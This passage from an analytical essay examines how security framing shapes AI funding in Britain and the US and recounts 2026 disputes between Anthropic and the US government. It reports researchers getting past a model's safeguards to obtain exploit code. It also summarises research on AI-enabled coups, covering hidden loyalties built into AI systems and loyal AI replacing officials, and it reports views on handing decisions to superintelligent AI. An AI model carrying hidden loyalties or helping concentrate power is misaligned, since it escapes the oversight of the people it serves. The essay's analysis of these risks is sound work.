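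The British institute is much better funded, but calling it a security body did not lead to a larger budget. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". Inflation will make the cut larger in real terms. The AI Security Institute also says it can mobilize more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

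Ministers allocated more money to projects meant to help the economy. The institute's £240 million over four years is 12 per cent of a £2 billion plan for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The same plan includes up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* says that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, will spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years. That figure covers all of AI, from mathematics to medicine, so it does not show how much will go to research on discrimination or job losses.

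Programmes devoted to such harms are much smaller. In 2023 UKRI announced Responsible AI UK, a £31 million research programme spread over several years. When the technology secretary dropped bias from the institute's remit, he cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which had offered companies up to £400,000 in total, about what the institute spends in two days.

American figures for research on social effects are even harder to add up. The NSF reports its AI spending as a whole, and a single grant may pay for both better algorithms and a study of their fairness. Some individual programmes can be compared, though. One on fairness in AI planned to spend $20 million over three years, half of it from Amazon. A later one on the safety of AI systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, also had $20 million, so in these two cases safety did not get more than fairness.

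Security framing did not cause the clearest cut to American research on domestic harms. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that did not fit its new priorities, and said it would no longer support work on misinformation or on diversity, equity and inclusion. It did not say that it needed the money for security. The White House then proposed cutting the NSF's 2026 budget by more than half while keeping its spending on AI roughly level. The administration's wish to lead the world in AI probably protected computer scientists from the proposed cut, but it did not protect the social scientists who study how AI affects workers. Congress rejected most of the cut.

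### One pair of budgets

Britain has the best figures for the test of share, level and loss because DSIT published five years of plans for both the institute and UKRI.

| | 2025/26 | 2029/30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66 million | £60 million | −9% |
| UKRI | £8,811 million | £9,986 million | +13% |
| Institute's budget as a percentage of UKRI's | 0.75% | 0.60% | −0.15 points |

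The institute's funding falls both as a share and in absolute terms. If its budget had grown as fast as UKRI's, it would receive about £75 million in 2029/30, £15 million more than planned. The gap is slightly overstated because the first UKRI figure leaves out a few programmes that DSIT managed itself.

How much funding research on social effects lost depends on what ministers would have done without the institute. If they had given all its money to such research, the loss would be £60 million a year, equal to 15 per cent of UKRI's average annual spending on AI. If they had saved the money or bought more computers with it, the loss would be zero. The renaming in 2025 makes little difference to this estimate, since the institute already existed and got no extra money with its new name. Britain was also already spending little on bias before the renaming.

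Britain pays far more for its testing institute than for the fairness programmes that ministers offered as a substitute, but these figures don't show that security framing took money from research on other harms. The plans don't break down the institute's budget by risk, so the table would not show a shift within the institute from bias to hacking.

### Foundations and their influence

Critics of the attention to catastrophic risk often point to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2023, Stephen McAleese added up its published grants and estimated that it had given about $336 million for AI safety since the mid-2010s, or roughly $40 million a year.

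In November 2023, ten foundations concerned with everyday harms pledged over $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025, another group of ten, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, which pledged $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labor and security. That is $100 million a year, more than twice Open Philanthropy's earlier annual average.

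The comparison is rough because one figure counts grants already made by a single foundation, while the other is a pledge by ten foundations, some of which would have funded similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy has also kept giving, offering $40 million for technical safety research alone in early 2025. Many grants do not fit either category. For example, a study of how to audit AI models could help prevent both cyberattacks and biased hiring. But it is no longer safe to assume that philanthropists neglect domestic harms. The warnings about catastrophe may have prompted some of the new pledges, though the foundations' announcements do not establish that.

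Open Philanthropy's critics often care more about where its money went than how much it gave. Its grants included $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019. It also funded RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer cites a *Wired* report that traced much of the work on the 2022 chip controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became White House advisers.

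On this account, the foundation paid for expertise because it feared a catastrophe, and the experts then helped make policy against China. Race framing benefited from money the foundation had given largely for other reasons. Officials who thought AGI was near had a reason to restrict China's access to chips, even if their main worry was losing control of AI.

Open Philanthropy explained the CSET grant differently. It said that whether AI benefits society depends partly on how well informed policymakers are about its benefits and risks, and it presented the centre as a way to inform them. Horizon says that its funders have no role in choosing or placing its fellows. Neither answer rules out influence, since a funder can shape a debate by choosing which kind of expert to support. For example, someone who studies chips at a security think tank will have more to say about exports than about hiring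 software.

The employment histories do not show that the grants changed the decision, either. Matheny had run an intelligence research agency before he founded CSET, and the government could have hired him even if CSET had never existed. Washington also had reasons to restrict chips that were unrelated to AGI, including China's military modernization. A stronger test would compare the bills, hearings and letters from offices that received Horizon fellows with those from similar offices that applied but did not get one. It would have to count work on discrimination and child safety as well as on China, because a fellow who knows AI might help an office with all of them.

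## Does security framing hide the abuse of AI power at home?

Race framing often presents competition between the United States and China as a contest between two kinds of government. OpenAI's 2025 proposals to the White House set democratic AI against the autocratic AI of the Chinese Communist Party, and Amodei's "entente" was a coalition of democracies. Critics object that this language treats authoritarianism as a foreign problem. If "autocratic AI" means Chinese AI, there is no ready name for an American agency that uses AI to watch Americans, and opponents can say that anyone who complains about it is helping China.

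Securitization theory predicts a more practical danger. Officials who gain secrecy and exceptional powers to meet a foreign threat may also use them at home. Security framing could therefore hide abuses of power or make them easier to commit. Two disputes between Anthropic and the American government in 2026 provide evidence on both points.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the earlier dispute, drawing on emails and sworn statements. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the Pentagon typed into the model. Despite these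 limits, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed the agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to comply. Otherwise he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

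Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused, and pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security while the other treated Claude as essential to it. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable, and he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

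Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". But the practice Amodei described is largely legal, so a contract for all lawful uses would permit it. Authoritarian drift could happen this way, because an agency would need no new law or announcement, only better software for data it could already buy.

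On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of putting American lives at risk. Hegseth accused it of "betrayal", announced the designation, and said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Critics of security framing would expect officials to treat an objection to domestic surveillance as disloyalty in this way. But neither man's post mentioned China, and Trump also attacked Anthropic as a "radical left" company. The episode is therefore better evidence about party politics and appeals to national security than about race framing.

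### A law written with saboteurs in mind

One of the laws that Hegseth used dates from 2010, when Congress passed it to protect military computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The Pentagon's early instructions referred to foreign intelligence, terrorists and other hostile elements. The law leaves out the procedures that normally protect a contractor before the government bars it. Instead, the secretary must consult officials, find in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The California court wrote that the law presumably omits the usual procedures because most such adversaries are foreigners without the same rights.

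This suggests how describing a threat as foreign can weaken protections at home. Legislators accept fewer safeguards on a power they expect officials to use against foreign saboteurs, and officials then use it against an American critic. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government later backed away from this claim because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon deploys it. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal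 designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

The court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. It wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026)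 quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work.

Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon is already running, so any such manipulation would have to come in a new version, which the Pentagon tests before using. Tests can miss things, though. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one judge called the technology "a fundamental black box". The government had conceded in California that Claude was no worse in this respect than any other model, so its distrust of Anthropic was the only reason left to single the company out.

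On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work.

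The Pentagon's best argument is that these decisions belong to an elected president rather than to Amodei, whom nobody elected. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the company's limits. Sitaraman and Pascal had raised the same worry about Elon Musk's control of satellite service in Ukraine. But this is a reason to find another supplier. The California court agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help. The argument doesn't explain why a company that sells software to the military should have to stop buying Anthropic's products for its own accounts department.

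### The order that shut off two models

By June the government was using Anthropic's newest technology in some agencies while fighting the company in court over its designation. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few organizations for cyber defence.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it cut off access for all users, including Americans.

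Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them.

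Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every other model in the company's own tests, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the view that those abilities were the problem.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this case the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

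The legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user sees only the answers, not the weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

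On 26 June the government let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The order had also affected the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flagged harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, help from its technical staff and a share of its computing power.

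Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Trump's order of 2 June had disclaimed any compulsory licensing of this kind. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. After the June directive, a developer had good reason to treat such a request as more than a suggestion. The technology site Noqta reported that Lutnick had warned Anthropic in a letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change".

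### Who could object

The government had a normal procedure for each kind of decision, and in both cases officials went around parts of it.

| | Supply chain designation | Export directive |
|---|---|---|
| Usual target of the power | Adversaries who might sabotage military systems | Chip exports to China; military-intelligence users in certain countries |
| Warning to Anthropic | An ultimatum, but no formal chance to respond before the ban | The order took effect at once; the two sides dispute what came before |
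| Reasons given | A short memorandum, which Anthropic received only after it sued | No details in the letter |
| Normal steps in question | Considering milder measures; notice and a chance to respond | Public notice; review by other agencies |
| Who went to court | Anthropic | One of Anthropic's customers |
| Result by late November 2026 | One ruling for each side, with a request for rehearing pending | Controls lifted after 18 days, with no ruling |

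In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick about the export directive. They asked whether his department had followed the public notice process that the law requires for new controls on emerging technology, and who in the administration could decide to restore access. But their letter does not oblige the department to stop.

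Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, asked a judge on 23 June to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Because the government lifted the order before a judge could rule, no court decided whether it was lawful, and the government kept the option of issuing another.

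Emergency powers are useful here because public consultation takes months, and describing a serious flaw in a consultation notice would help attackers find it. This justifies a short order followed quickly by reasons and an independent review. Days earlier, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, so Anthropic objected to how the government had used such a power rather than to the power itself.

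### Publicity, and what it depended on

These disputes are weak evidence that security framing hides domestic abuses of power. The American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did 149 former judges, retired military officers, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Calling the case a matter of national security attracted critics who would probably have ignored an ordinary contract dispute.

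Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon, was also a leading promoter of the rivalry with China. Amodei opened his February statement by stressing the need to defeat "autocratic adversaries", and said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He then applied the same standard to his own government, warning that AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". If the complaint about China is that it watches its citizens, Americans can ask whether Washington does the same. Race framing gives critics this argument, though it also makes some of them look disloyal.

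Still, Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. This distinction is common in American law, but it also fits the critics' point that race framing makes the rights of people at home and abroad look like separate subjects.

The publicity also depended on a company refusing the government's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though he was criticizing a competitor. When a supplier accepts the government's terms, there is no lawsuit and no judge to make officials hand over their memoranda. If security framing does hide abuses, it probably hides them in contracts like these, and the Anthropic case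 is little guide to how many there are.

There is better evidence that the security label gave officials a way to override a company. In both disputes, officials acted first and gave few reasons, using powers that lawmakers and regulators had designed mainly for foreign threats. The designation threatened a business that had refused to drop a limit on surveillance, and nine months later the courts had still not settled whether the designation was legal. But neither dispute established that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's refusal may have prevented that, or the Pentagon may never have intended it.

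### How a few people could use AI to take power

A government can become more authoritarian without anyone planning to seize power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes governments handing regulatory decisions and enforcement to automated systems without meaningful oversight, so that human discretion gradually disappears. Officials can decline to impose a penalty they think is unjust, and automating enforcement removes that check unless someone programs in an exception.

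Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider a more extreme possibility. Anyone planning a coup has needed the cooperation of many people, and AI could remove that need in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone.
- A few people could keep for themselves the models that are best at strategy, weapons development and hacking.

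Forethought, the research organization that published the work, considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the people most likely to attempt such a coup. It warns that one could happen even in an established democracy. On this view, the people racing to protect democracy from foreign dictators are among those citizens most need to watch.

A race could make each of these dangers worse. An army that rushes has less time to check its AI systems for hidden loyalties. Secrecy that protects a lead also gives only a few people access to the best models, as a new Manhattan Project would. But strong security makes it harder for a spy or a disloyal employee to tamper with a model.

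*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that if growth keeps accelerating, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger over time. Aschenbrenner used similar reasoning to argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. The reasoning also applies to a single company or agency inside the United States.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their models for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Having several suppliers protects a government from hidden control by any one of them, but, as the Pentagon dispute shows, it also makes one supplier's refusal easy to get around. A limit on surveillance is secure only if all the suppliers insist on it or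 a law imposes it.

All of this is forecasting. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and nobody has yet used such AI to carry out a coup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe, and that a convincing account must explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Some of them worked in 2026, when a judge ruled against the president and the export controls ended within three weeks.

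### What developers promise

None of the four main safety frameworks in force in late 2025 listed the seizure of power by a government or company as a danger to test for. Developers deal with the subject mostly in documents about how their models should behave and how customers may use them. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledged that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and the 2025 version of its Model Spec, the rules for its models' behaviour, bars their use for mass surveillance.

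In February 2025, by contrast, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In the post explaining its new principles, Google cited a global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead. This comes closer than either of Anthropic's disputes to a case of race framing displacing a limit on surveillance. But Google also had a commercial interest in defence work and might have dropped the pledge without the race framing.

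The companies can rewrite these promises. In November 2026 their leaders argued over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so and in many cases should. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's AI chief, said humans should stay in charge. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

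Amodei's condition is stricter than keeping humans in charge, which would still allow an obedient automated army to be commanded by a president or by the head of the company that built it.
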